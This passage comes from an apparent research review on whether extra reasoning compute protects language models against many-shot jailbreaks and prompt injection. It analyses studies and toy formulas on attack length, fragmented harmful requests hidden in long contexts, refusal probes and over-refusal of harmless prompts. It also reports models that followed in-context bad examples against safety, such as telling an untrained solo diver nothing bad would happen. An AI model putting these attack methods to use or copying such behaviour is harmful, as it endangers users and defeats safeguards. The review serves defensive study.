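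With large changes to the images allowed, the defence raised the average number of steps the attacker needed against the heavily trained version from about 25 to 63. Against the version with no such training, it raised the number only from about 6 to 7. When the attacker could make only smaller changes, the defence also helped the lightly trained version, raising the number of steps from about 19 to 27.

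The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested reasoning instead of a repeated sentence. In the open model InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, thousands of extra reasoning tokens significantly improved robustness only after the researchers had trained the part that processes images to withstand alterations.

McDonald and colleagues ran no many-shot tests, so their account of the arithmetic results extends the hypothesis from images to text. The hypothesis's prediction for very long attacks is also unclear. As the attacker adds examples, each one remains familiar, but the prompt as a whole looks less like anything in training. Reasoning should keep working if the familiarity of the individual examples is what matters, but its benefit could shrink at the lengths where the attack is strongest if longer prompts make the instructions harder to follow.

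The hypothesis also qualifies the optimistic view. Zaremba and colleagues emphasise that their models needed no training against the attack, but McDonald and colleagues found that the benefit of compute depended on what training had already achieved, and they recommend using both training and compute. On their account, how much reasoning is enough depends on the model, and for some models and inputs no amount may be enough.

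### How far the evidence reaches

The claim that attack success tends to zero is about compute growing without limit, but Zaremba and colleagues tested only a limited range of compute. They acknowledge this and leave open whether success would reach zero in every setting.

If a heat map shows zero successes in 100 samples, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker who can try a 3% attack 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A near-zero success rate is therefore a strong result when a web page has one chance to mislead a model, but less reassuring when an attacker can keep sending the same prompt.

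The benefit of reasoning can also level off, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, using prompts that contained no attack. Each programming task came with 12 coding-style instructions, many of which conflicted. Numbered tags ranked the instructions, and the prompt explained which one to follow in a conflict. GPT-5.4 completed 15.5% of the tasks correctly with no reasoning and 60.9% at high effort, where its performance seemed to level off. Much as in the arithmetic test, the prompt gave a clear rule and marked every instruction it applied to, but the model still failed about four in ten tasks at high effort.

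Those tasks were much harder than ignoring a span. The model had to satisfy six winning instructions on average, and a single mistake meant failure. The result is therefore a poor guide to the arithmetic attack, where the outcome depends mostly on one decision. But it is evidence against the broader premise that a clear rule and enough reasoning are always sufficient. Zaremba and colleagues saw a hint of the same limit with their optimised numerical inputs, where the models struggled most when the real problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

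For simple rules, the limited range of compute tested leaves a gap in the evidence but gives little reason to expect the trend to reverse. Wu and colleagues tested models across a 160-fold range of reasoning lengths, and the models generally kept getting better at ignoring hidden instructions as they reasoned for longer. The optimistic view is strongest in cases where the model has one clear thing to do and the attacker can't retry indefinitely.

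### Ignoring a span and refusing a request

In the arithmetic test, the model mainly has to ignore the examples and answer the innocent question that follows them. In a jailbreak, the final request is harmful, so a model that ignores the examples still has to recognise the harm and refuse.

Supporters of the optimistic view can reply that this second step is often easy. Safety-trained models usually refuse a plainly harmful request made on its own, so if reasoning lets the model set the examples aside, it should respond as it would have without them. This argument is stronger for requests that clearly break the rules than for those that are acceptable in some circumstances. In OpenAI's own tests, however, the clear decline in attack success seen in arithmetic did not appear for harmful requests.

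The reply also depends on the model realising that it should ignore the examples, although a plain jailbreak contains no instruction to ignore them.

Kariyappa and Suh show that a reasoning model can lose track of an instruction even when it is in the prompt. They placed harmless exchanges between an instruction and a later request that conflicted with it, then used the reasoning traces to identify where each failure began. When the two messages were adjacent, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures came from giving priority to the wrong one. As the distance grew, more of its failures came from reasoning that left out or misstated the original instruction.

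In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, to answer only in English, and a user later asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when there was one exchange in between, but never did when there were eight. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the messages conflicted, it was almost always right. It could recognise the conflict but did not act on it in ordinary conversation. Zaremba and colleagues claim that compute helps in one condition, which does not cover this problem.

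The arithmetic prompts also placed the instruction before all the examples, so a longer attack pushed it further from the problem. The models' success suggests that enough reasoning can recover a distant instruction. However, the closing tag directly before the problem helped by referring back to the instruction, and a plain jailbreak contains no such reminder.

Long prompts can hide the harmful purpose as well as the rule. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that when a model had to piece that purpose together from scattered fragments, more reasoning effort made it refuse more often but did not eliminate unsafe answers.

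A training experiment offers some evidence that ignoring lower-priority instructions and refusing unsafe requests are related skills. In *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI researchers Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini, a small reasoning model, to put higher-priority instructions first when instructions conflict. They used simple tasks that a program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret, and left out jailbreaks because judging them is too subjective. The model's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained as helpful as before.

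Training on clear-cut conflicts thus also improved how the model handled harmful requests, at least when the policy was in its context. This weakens the objection that results on unambiguous tasks are irrelevant to refusal. But the improvement came from changing the model's weights, and the model could already reason before this training yet still had room to improve.

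## The case that reasoning only delays the attack

Someone can accept all of OpenAI's arithmetic results and still expect a long enough attack to succeed. On this view, more reasoning raises the number of shots an attacker needs, as safety training did for earlier models, but an attacker with enough room in the prompt can add the extra shots.

### Precedents for a delay

Earlier remedies mostly changed how many examples the attack needs before it works. Anil and colleagues tried ordinary safety training and training on the attack itself, and neither changed the exponent of the power law. A higher reasoning effort doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still learns from the examples in the prompt. Reasoning only adds text to the context, and it would be surprising if that changed the exponent when retraining did not.

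OpenAI's data are consistent with the view that reasoning only delays the attack. On the heat maps, longer attacks succeed more often at the same level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues saw something similar with optimised input vectors, which ordinary users can't submit. With no limit on the size of the vectors, adding more of them quickly brought the success rate close to 100%. With a limit, more reasoning helped the model resist, but an attacker with enough vectors still often succeeded at the compute levels tested.

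*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) adds a theoretical argument. It proves, within its mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. The probability of triggering it increases with the prompt's length. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. A reasoning model that followed the attacker's examples in one trace out of a million would still have some chance of the behaviour. But the proof only shows that suitable prompts exist, not that a list of examples is one of them or that such a prompt would fit in a context window. According to Anil and colleagues, it also assumes that models update on their context as a Bayesian learner would.

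Under that assumption, if each shot doubles the odds of compliance, as in the earlier Bayesian example, an attacker needs only about ten more shots to offset reasoning that cuts those odds a thousandfold. Reasoning would do more than delay the attack only if its effect grew with the number of shots. This could happen, because the trick is more obvious when two hundred sums all come to 42 than when two do.

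Meanwhile, context windows are growing, so attackers can fit more shots into a prompt. Anil and colleagues already cite a window of 10 million tokens. At about 270 tokens per shot, it would hold some 37,000 shots, well over a hundred times as many as their longest attacks contained.

Not all the precedents support this case, however. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slope by fine-tuning a small model, at least up to 48 shots. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports a success rate that stayed flat over a wider range of shots, without retraining. Attacks on undefended Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time with 32 shots and 39.5% with 256. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded less often, but their success rates also rose, to 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. When the researchers added a single example of a refusal to each prompt, the rate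 stayed at around 4% or lower on all four models tested, from 32 shots to 256.

The same researchers describe each harmful example as a small push on the model's internal representation of the request, away from the region associated with refusal. If these pushes added up, enough of them should outweigh one refusal, but they didn't over an eightfold increase in shots. A remedy can therefore hold down the attack's success rate over a wide range of shot counts, but experiments must determine whether reasoning does so.

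### Two limits that are easy to confuse

OpenAI's finding on arithmetic describes what happens to a fixed attack as compute keeps growing. Breaking the pattern requires a different finding, that success stays below a low ceiling as the number of shots keeps growing and compute stays fixed.

The first limit doesn't imply the second. For example, suppose the attack succeeds with probability n/(n + c), where n is the number of shots and c is the amount of compute in arbitrary units.

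With 100 shots, success is 50% at a compute of 100, 1% at 9,900 and 0.01% at 999,900. Success tends to zero as compute grows, as OpenAI reported. If compute stays at 9,900, where the 100-shot attack almost always failed, success returns to 50% with 9,900 shots and reaches 99% with about 980,000. An attacker with enough shots can therefore overcome any fixed amount of compute, even though a defender with enough compute can defeat any given attack.

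OpenAI's finding that attack success tends to zero as compute grows is consistent with this formula, in which reasoning only delays the attack. It is also consistent with a formula in which reasoning limits the attack's success, so that it never passes 5% at a given level of compute, as long as that limit falls as compute grows.

The heat maps could in principle show whether reasoning only delays the attack or breaks the pattern. Suppose compute increases to the right, attack length increases upwards, and a line joins the points where the attack succeeds 5% of the time. If reasoning only delays the attack, the line keeps sloping up and to the right, because a longer attack can offset each increase in compute. If reasoning breaks the pattern, the line eventually turns vertical, and to the right of it no attack reaches 5%, however long. A map that covers only moderate attack lengths may show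 a steep line without showing whether it ever becomes vertical.

### Copying and rejecting

A slightly more detailed model shows what would have to be true of the reasoning itself. The model is only an illustration and isn't fitted to any data.

Suppose that a reasoning model can respond to a many-shot attack in two ways. Either its reasoning rejects the examples, in which case the attack fails, or it doesn't, in which case the model copies the pattern as a model without reasoning would. Let q be the chance that the reasoning rejects the examples, and p the chance that copying produces the attacker's answer. Then:

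success = (1 − q) · p

Extra shots raise p, which can approach 100%. The long-run outcome therefore depends on what extra shots do to q.

If the probability q that the model's reasoning rejects the examples stays at 0.95 however many shots the prompt contains, the attack's success rate can never exceed 5%. Reasoning then keeps additional shots from raising success above that limit, even though the model is still just as prone to copying the examples when its reasoning fails to reject them.

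But suppose that 1 − q, the chance that the reasoning fails to reject the examples, grows in proportion to the number of shots divided by the effort, until it reaches 100%. Doubling the effort then halves this chance, and doubling the shots returns it to its earlier value. If copying almost always works, an attacker facing twice the effort needs twice as many shots. If copying works less often, slightly fewer than twice as many are enough, because the added shots also raise p.

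The table gives numbers for both versions. It takes p from the undefended model in the earlier power-law example, with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. In both versions, the reasoning fails to reject the examples 5% of the time at 256 shots and normal effort, and doubling the effort halves that chance.

| | 64 shots | 256 shots | 1,024 shots | 4,096 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q unaffected by shots, normal effort | 1.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
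| q unaffected by shots, double effort | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| q falls with shots, normal effort | 0.5% | 3.0% | 16% | 71% |
| q falls with shots, double effort | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.8% | 35% |

At 256 shots, the two versions give identical results at both levels of effort. A researcher who tested only that attack would see its success rate fall towards zero as effort increased, but couldn't tell which version is true, however far they raised the effort. At 64 shots, the version that eventually fails looks safer than the other. The difference becomes obvious only at 1,024 shots and above.

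Under the formula, a delay is easier to detect once the attack succeeds almost every time at minimal effort, because p then has little room left to grow. If more shots still produce a large rise in success at higher effort, that rise has to come from a fall in q. Before that point, p is still rising, so adding shots can increase success even if q never changes. The upward trend on OpenAI's maps is therefore weaker evidence for a delay than it first appears.

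The illustration's formula doesn't allow for a model that rejects the attacker's text and still gives 42, as happened in one of OpenAI's printed traces. The formula also treats p as independent of effort, but when the attacker wanted seven times the right answer, the model needed some reasoning to work out that number. In that case p rises with effort at first while 1 − q falls, which could produce the initial rise in success that OpenAI observed.

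### Why the sensitive measurement is hard to repeat

The two versions in the table differ by little more than one percentage point at 64 shots, so counting successes might not distinguish them. Negative log-likelihood could, but for a reasoning model researchers have to estimate it from a sample of the many possible traces, and the sample can easily miss the traces that contribute most to the likelihood.

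Suppose one trace in 1,000 accepts the examples, and the probability of 42 is 90% after such a trace and one in a million after any other. The overall probability of 42 is about 0.09%, a negative log-likelihood of 7.0. But a sample of 100 traces has about a 90% chance of containing none that accepts the examples. A researcher with such a sample would report a negative log-likelihood of 13.8 and conclude that the attack was hundreds of times less likely to work than it is. On a model without reasoning, a single pass through the prompt gives the right value, however small the probability.

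The researcher also has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead would give 13.8 in this example, even with unlimited samples, because the rare trace that matters would barely affect the result.

Zaremba and colleagues used log-probabilities to optimise their numerical vectors. They sampled traces from the model, then adjusted the vectors to make each trace, followed by the attacker's answer, more probable. This objective did not measure how likely the answer was across all traces. They measured how well the attack worked by sampling new responses and counting successes.

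If the traces stay hidden, outside researchers can do even this much only with open models, and it takes a lot of compute. Sampling 1,000 traces of 5,000 tokens for each of 100 prompts means generating 500 million tokens, which gives one point on one curve. Estimating an exponent would require several attack lengths at several levels of reasoning effort.

### What length does on its own

The view that reasoning only delays the attack is more plausible if there is a reason for q to fall as the attack gets longer. One possible reason is that long prompts weaken a model's safeguards or its reasoning, whatever the prompts contain.

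*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* tests the effects of prompt length and number of shots separately. The researchers filled prompts of up to 128K (2¹⁷) tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, so the longest prompts had the same length but very different numbers of shots. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families on 50 clearly harmful requests and repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order. The success rate mostly followed prompt length. It rose sharply near the maximum length, whether the prompt contained a few long examples or many short ones.

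The content of the examples mattered little. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did one example repeated hundreds of times. On the Llama 3.1 models, meaningless placeholder text also worked at least as well. If this is right, some of what looks like learning from examples may be a general loss of safe behaviour in long prompts. A reasoning model could then correctly dismiss every example as irrelevant and still behave less safely because the prompt is long.

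This result is limited because most of the tests also used an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. With a safe instruction, the models mainly resisted until close to the maximum length. Success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the end of the context window, rather than following a power law. The final rise may reflect models breaking down near the longest context they support. Arora and colleagues saw many models deteriorate there, so they discarded the last 10% of the data. A model with a larger window might not show the rise until much longer contexts.

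The result also conflicts with Anil and colleagues' finding that examples from a single unrelated category failed where diverse ones worked. The later researchers suggest the difference may arise because they used public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new examples. None of the tested models was a reasoning model. Length alone also can't explain the arithmetic attack, because placeholder text might make a model bad at sums but wouldn't make it answer 42 in particular.

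For reasoning models, the more direct concern is that a long prompt may shorten the reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problems with and without irrelevant text in front. On 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a long extract from Shakespeare's plays cut the average reasoning of gpt-oss-120b from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64%. A single unrelated exchange earlier in the conversation could shorten reasoning even more. On a set of hard science questions, it cut the reasoning of Gemini 3 Flash Preview by 74%, though the model's accuracy hardly changed.

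Reasoning shortened gradually as the irrelevant insertions grew, as it would have to if reasoning only delays the attack. A few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer insertions shortened it by about half. The models mostly cut back on checking their answers. In Qwen3-32B, the long insertion shortened the part of the trace before the first candidate answer by 12% and the part after it by 36%.

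In OpenAI's published arithmetic trace, the model's reasoning started with 42 and returned to the instruction only later. If a longer attack makes a model less likely to revisit its first idea, q will fall as shots accumulate. Rodionov and colleagues didn't test this, since the text they inserted contained no attack and didn't point to a wrong answer. In the traces they sampled, the models' output labeled the extra text irrelevant and moved on.

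OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt that the effect explains much in the o1 models. Zaremba and colleagues checked whether their attacks made the models reason less. In most cases the amount of reasoning did not change significantly, and in some it increased.

### Length and effort in the same experiment

Fu and colleagues varied both the length of the context and the reasoning effort, so their study is unusually relevant even though it isn't about many-shot attacks. They took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and split each into two to four fragments, none of which stated the full request. For example, one fragment might describe an action and another its target. The researchers scattered the fragments through the text of books and ended the prompt with a neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure. Some prompts had no added text, and others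 had contexts of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. As a control, some prompts contained the original request in one piece.

An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted an answer as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning that it fulfilled the harmful request. Across 15 models, an average of 55% of answers to the fragmented requests were safe with no added text, compared with 43% with 16,000 tokens of added text and 42% with 64,000. Models could usually put the pieces together. When the researchers split harmless requests in the same way, gpt-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of them at every length.

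For gpt-oss-120b, they repeated the test at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the share of safe answers, averaged over the three ways of splitting the requests.

| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

More reasoning effort made the model safer at both context lengths, especially the longer one, but the longer context made it less safe at every level of effort. With 64,000 tokens and high effort, the model gave fewer safe answers than with no added text and low effort, so raising the effort did not make up for the longer context.

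The traces of the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggest why effort helped. At 16,000 tokens, the model failed to recognise the reconstructed request as harmful in 73% of cases at low effort and 13% at high effort. In another 10% of cases at high effort, it gave a warning but still complied.

This looks like a delay, since performance falls at every level of effort as the prompt grows. However, the task differs from a many-shot attack in ways that limit the comparison. The prompts contain no examples of an assistant complying, so the model has no pattern to copy. Longer prompts add only filler, not more harmful material. The final instruction is neutral, whereas a many-shot jailbreak ends with an openly harmful request. The model's main difficulty in this task is noticing what it has been asked to do.

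The control condition, in which the harmful request appeared in one piece, is closer to a jailbreak in that respect, and it supports the delaying view much less. The average share of safe answers fell only from 100% with no added text to 95% at 64,000 tokens. Most models hardly changed, though Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 55%. Length alone, at least up to 64,000 tokens, doesn't seem to stop most recent models from refusing a harmful request that appears in one piece.

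Longer contexts did not always keep strengthening the fragmented attack, either. The average barely changed between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to about 71% of the fragmented requests at 16,000 tokens and 78% at 64,000, while gpt-oss-120b's rate fell from about 58% to 40%. Three lengths are too few to show whether a curve has levelled off for good, but the results suggest that models may differ in this.

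### What a defender can do about a delay

A delay can still be a good defence. Defenders can make the model reason for longer when an attack is longer, and prompt length is easy to measure, unlike many features of an attack.

In the invented example where q falls with shots, the reasoning fails to reject the examples 5% of the time as long as effort grows in proportion to the number of shots. If that takes 5,000 reasoning tokens at 256 shots, it takes 80,000 at 4,096 shots. That is a lot of reasoning, but not unreasonable for a prompt of more than a million tokens, and a developer could reserve it for prompts with a lot of untrusted text. But if the chance of failure grew with the square of the number of shots, the same protection would take well over a million reasoning tokens. Whether a defender can keep up therefore depends on how much extra effort it takes to offset each doubling of the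 number of shots, and nobody has published that figure for a many-shot attack.

Raising effort also helps only if the model uses the extra reasoning well, which it may not do when the context is crowded with irrelevant text. When Rodionov and colleagues added a prompt that asked for maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more with the Shakespeare extract in place, but its reasoning was still 51% shorter than without the extract. They then fine-tuned a small model to keep its reasoning long despite irrelevant context. With 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, its reasoning was about 60% longer than before the fine-tuning, but its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point and stayed well below its score without the added context.

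McDonald and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on the model, and it depends on the setting too. Wu and colleagues found that if attackers can read the reasoning trace, more compute consistently makes a model *less* robust. Hiding the trace may not fully solve this, because attackers have ways to extract hidden reasoning, and models that use tools while reasoning can expose part of it.

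The other response is to limit the context an attacker can fill. In OpenAI's arithmetic test, the attacker controls only a marked span, and a developer could cap the length of such spans but still let the user submit a long contract or codebase. This would suit a model that reads web pages or emails from strangers. It would do little against an ordinary many-shot jailbreak, where the attacker is the user and writes the whole prompt.

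## The case that reasoning rarely changes the outcome

On safety questions, the outcome of an attack may depend little on the reasoning trace. Once a model has processed the prompt, it may already be heading for a refusal or for compliance, and the trace may do little more than lead up to that answer. More reasoning would then neither break the pattern set by the shots nor delay it, since both effects require the trace to influence the outcome. As shots accumulated, the attack's success would follow nearly the same curve at low and high effort, and a developer who wanted a safer model would have to change its training or its prompt.

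The main evidence for this view comes from ordinary refusals, not many-shot attacks. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless prompts, many of which look risky. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers judged it to be one.

Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong kind of answer and which way its answers shifted when the researchers turned thinking on.

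| Model | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | More compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | More compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | More compliance |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | More refusal |

### Predicting the answer from the first token

A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers. Ri and colleagues recorded this list at the first token of the reasoning trace and trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They tested the probe only on prompts they had not used to train it.

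They reported two measures of the probe's accuracy. The AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen prompt that the model went on to refuse than to a randomly chosen prompt that it went on to answer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Across the four models, it ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of refusals and the share of compliant answers that the probe predicts correctly. It ranged from 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's abstract gives only the top of that range.

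A probe given only the text of the trace's first token predicted the answer little better than chance on most of the models. The researchers also trained probes at 20 points along the prompt and found a weak signal through most of it, then a sharp rise near the end. In a many-shot prompt, that rise would come after all of the attacker's examples, so the examples could have determined the answer before the trace begins.

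Something similar happens when models choose actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it produced any reasoning tokens. Altering the internal signal that the probe had found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often contained arguments for the new decision rather than against it. These reversals are evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects, whereas a probe alone shows only that the information is present.

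### What the rest of the trace adds

To find out how early the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues generated eight traces for each prompt and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut they sampled eight final answers and measured how much those answers disagreed. A score of 0 means all eight answers agree, and eight coin flips would score 0.875 on average. The models scored below 0.2 with only the first 20% of the trace, and disagreement fell further as more of the trace was kept. If every prompt behaved alike, a score of 0.2 would mean that about 95% of answers agreed. But the score is an average, so the answers may still have split on a minority of prompts.

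The test can miss the effect of later reasoning, because answers sampled after the first 20% of a trace can agree with one another and still differ from the answer the model would have given after the other 80%. An appendix partly addresses this by reporting how often the models complied at each length. For most models, compliance tended to rise with more of the trace, so the later reasoning did have some effect, but it didn't make them more likely to refuse.

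The traces often look more deliberative than these results suggest they are. Ri and colleagues had three large commercial models label each sentence in the traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces contained at least one swing from one side to the other. For each swing, they sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three quarters of the swings happened when at least 95% of the answers already fell on one side.

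With 100 answers on each side, this test would miss small shifts. When a swing did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time. Reasoning sometimes changes the models' answers about safety, but not often.

### Switching thinking on and stretching it out

The most direct test compared each model with thinking switched off and on. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt in each condition and took the majority as the prompt's label. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful or harmless.

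At the lower end of that range, thinking changed the majority answer on three prompts in ten, which is hard to call rare. But the changes didn't make any model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three models complied more often with both kinds of prompt, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, so thinking traded one type of error for the other. The results were similar on a softer measure that counted any shift in the right direction, even if the majority answer stayed the same, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

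If thinking makes a model more willing to comply in general, a higher effort setting could reduce the number of shots an attacker needs in a many-shot attack. That would be worse for a defender than if reasoning only delayed the attack.

Ri and colleagues also forced the models to reason past the point where they would normally stop, by blocking the token that ends the trace. The extra reasoning made little difference on either harmful or harmless prompts. Before the normal stopping point, GPT-OSS-20B complied with fewer harmful requests the longer it reasoned, but it also refused more harmless ones. The other models mostly became more compliant. Wu and colleagues had found gains from longer traces, but their prompts told the models what to ignore.

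Existing defences did not improve the models' judgement either. Ri and colleagues tested nine, three of which insert safety reminders or checks into the reasoning trace and six of which retrain the model. None reduced both harmful compliance and refusals of harmless prompts on any of the four models. ThinkSafe, a retraining method, cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%.

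These experiments did not test a many-shot attack. The harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, which includes jailbreak-style requests, and from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about risks to national security and public safety. Ri and colleagues describe neither as many-shot, and they list many-shot attacks among the jailbreaks whose interaction with reasoning is still unclear. They write that longer thinking might help a model resist such attacks, or that the attacks might steer the model early in its thinking. Their results make the second possibility plausible, but a model could respond differently to a prompt with 200 examples than to a single harmful request.

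### Bad examples and unrelated questions

A study that put examples in the prompt comes closer to a many-shot attack. Earlier research found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) showed that examples in the prompt can cause this without any training.

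The examples gave bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Another set gave false answers to general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA, a public test. The final question was harmless and came from a different domain. One such question was whether humans should always control AI systems. After examples of bad medical advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that AI makes better decisions in almost every scenario. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned.

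The table gives the share of misaligned answers with 16 examples in the prompt.

| Model | After harmful advice | After false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2 0905 (no thinking) | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0% | 4.5% |
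| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct (no thinking) | 0% | 0% |

Two examples were enough to produce some misaligned answers, and the rates generally rose with more examples. In an older group of models tested with 64 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave misaligned answers 17% of the time after examples of financial advice, 8% after medical advice and 2% after sports advice. Qwen3 Max stayed at 4% or below. Examples of insecure code had no effect on any model, perhaps because they looked too different from the questions that followed.

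The pattern also had to be fairly consistent. Replacing a quarter of the false answers with correct ones cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 24.2% to 7.9%, and replacing half cut it to 1.6%. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and found that in Gemini it depended on the prompt presenting the examples as behaviour to continue.

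Explicit reasoning gave no reliable protection. After examples of false answers, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2's misalignment rate was 2.1% to 5.6% with thinking and 0% to 1.4% without. Qwen3 Next also had a higher rate with thinking. After examples of harmful advice, neither pair of models showed a significant difference. The versions in each pair differ in training as well as in whether they reason, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it is evidence against assuming that reasoning models will reliably resist bad examples.

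The traces suggest that the models often recognized the danger. In a sample of 264 traces that led to misaligned answers, 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one question, a person planned to scuba dive alone in the ocean without any training. Gemini 3 Pro identified a conflict in its trace between completing the pattern of incorrect answers and giving safe advice. It noted that a warning would break the pattern, then answered that nothing bad would happen. Another trace for the same question prioritized safety, and the answer listed the ways an untrained diver can die.

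Afonin and colleagues concluded that the goal of safety competes with the goal of following the context. To test this, they added a line at the start of the prompt telling the model which goal to put first. Telling models to prioritise safety reduced the rate of misaligned answers, and telling them to prioritise the context generally increased it, though not in Grok 4. These results fit their hypothesis, but a model that simply obeys instructions would behave the same way.

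The study only partly supports the view that reasoning rarely changes the outcome. It shows that reasoning models can notice a danger and still follow the examples, so reasoning doesn't guarantee safety. It doesn't show that the outcome was settled before the reasoning began, and the two scuba traces hint at the opposite. The set-up also differs from a many-shot jailbreak, because most of the results used 16 examples, all inside a single user message, and the final question wasn't a request for anything harmful.

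### Predictable answers can still depend on reasoning

Being able to predict a model's answer before it reasons does not show that the reasoning has no effect. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows why, using five small instruction-tuned models, none of them specialised reasoning models, and questions with two possible answers. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe predicted its final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks.

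On logic puzzles, the probe for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.88, well within the range that Ri and colleagues report for refusals. Despite this strong early signal, reasoning corrected a large share of the model's answers, raising its accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with other text. When they used an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, as one would expect if the models had settled on most answers in advance. But when they used reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task that asked whether a statement contained an anachronism, even though the models hardly needed reasoning for that task. A model can thus settle on an answer in advance and still change it when the text in its trace supports a different one.

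Decisions may be predictable early simply because the prompts are easy. A model may refuse a blatant request immediately because there is nothing to work out, and Ri and colleagues accept that an early decision on such a prompt is no failure. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions unrelated to safety, and found that difficulty strongly affected how early the answer could be predicted. On questions that mostly required recall, a probe could predict the answer from early in the trace. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning progressed.

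Ri and colleagues can reply that they deliberately chose difficult prompts. Qwen3-8B complied 11.9% of the time on the blatant requests in AdvBench, against 85.7% on WildJailbreak. But a high rate of wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean that the model was uncertain. A well-disguised request may look harmless from the start, in which case nothing prompts the model to weigh whether to refuse.

### Prompts on which the trace decides

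The strongest evidence against the outcome being settled before the model reasons comes from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), which includes two of the same models. The study generated five reasoning traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace. A judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the outcome is settled before the model reasons, answers from a single trace should vary as much as answers from all five.

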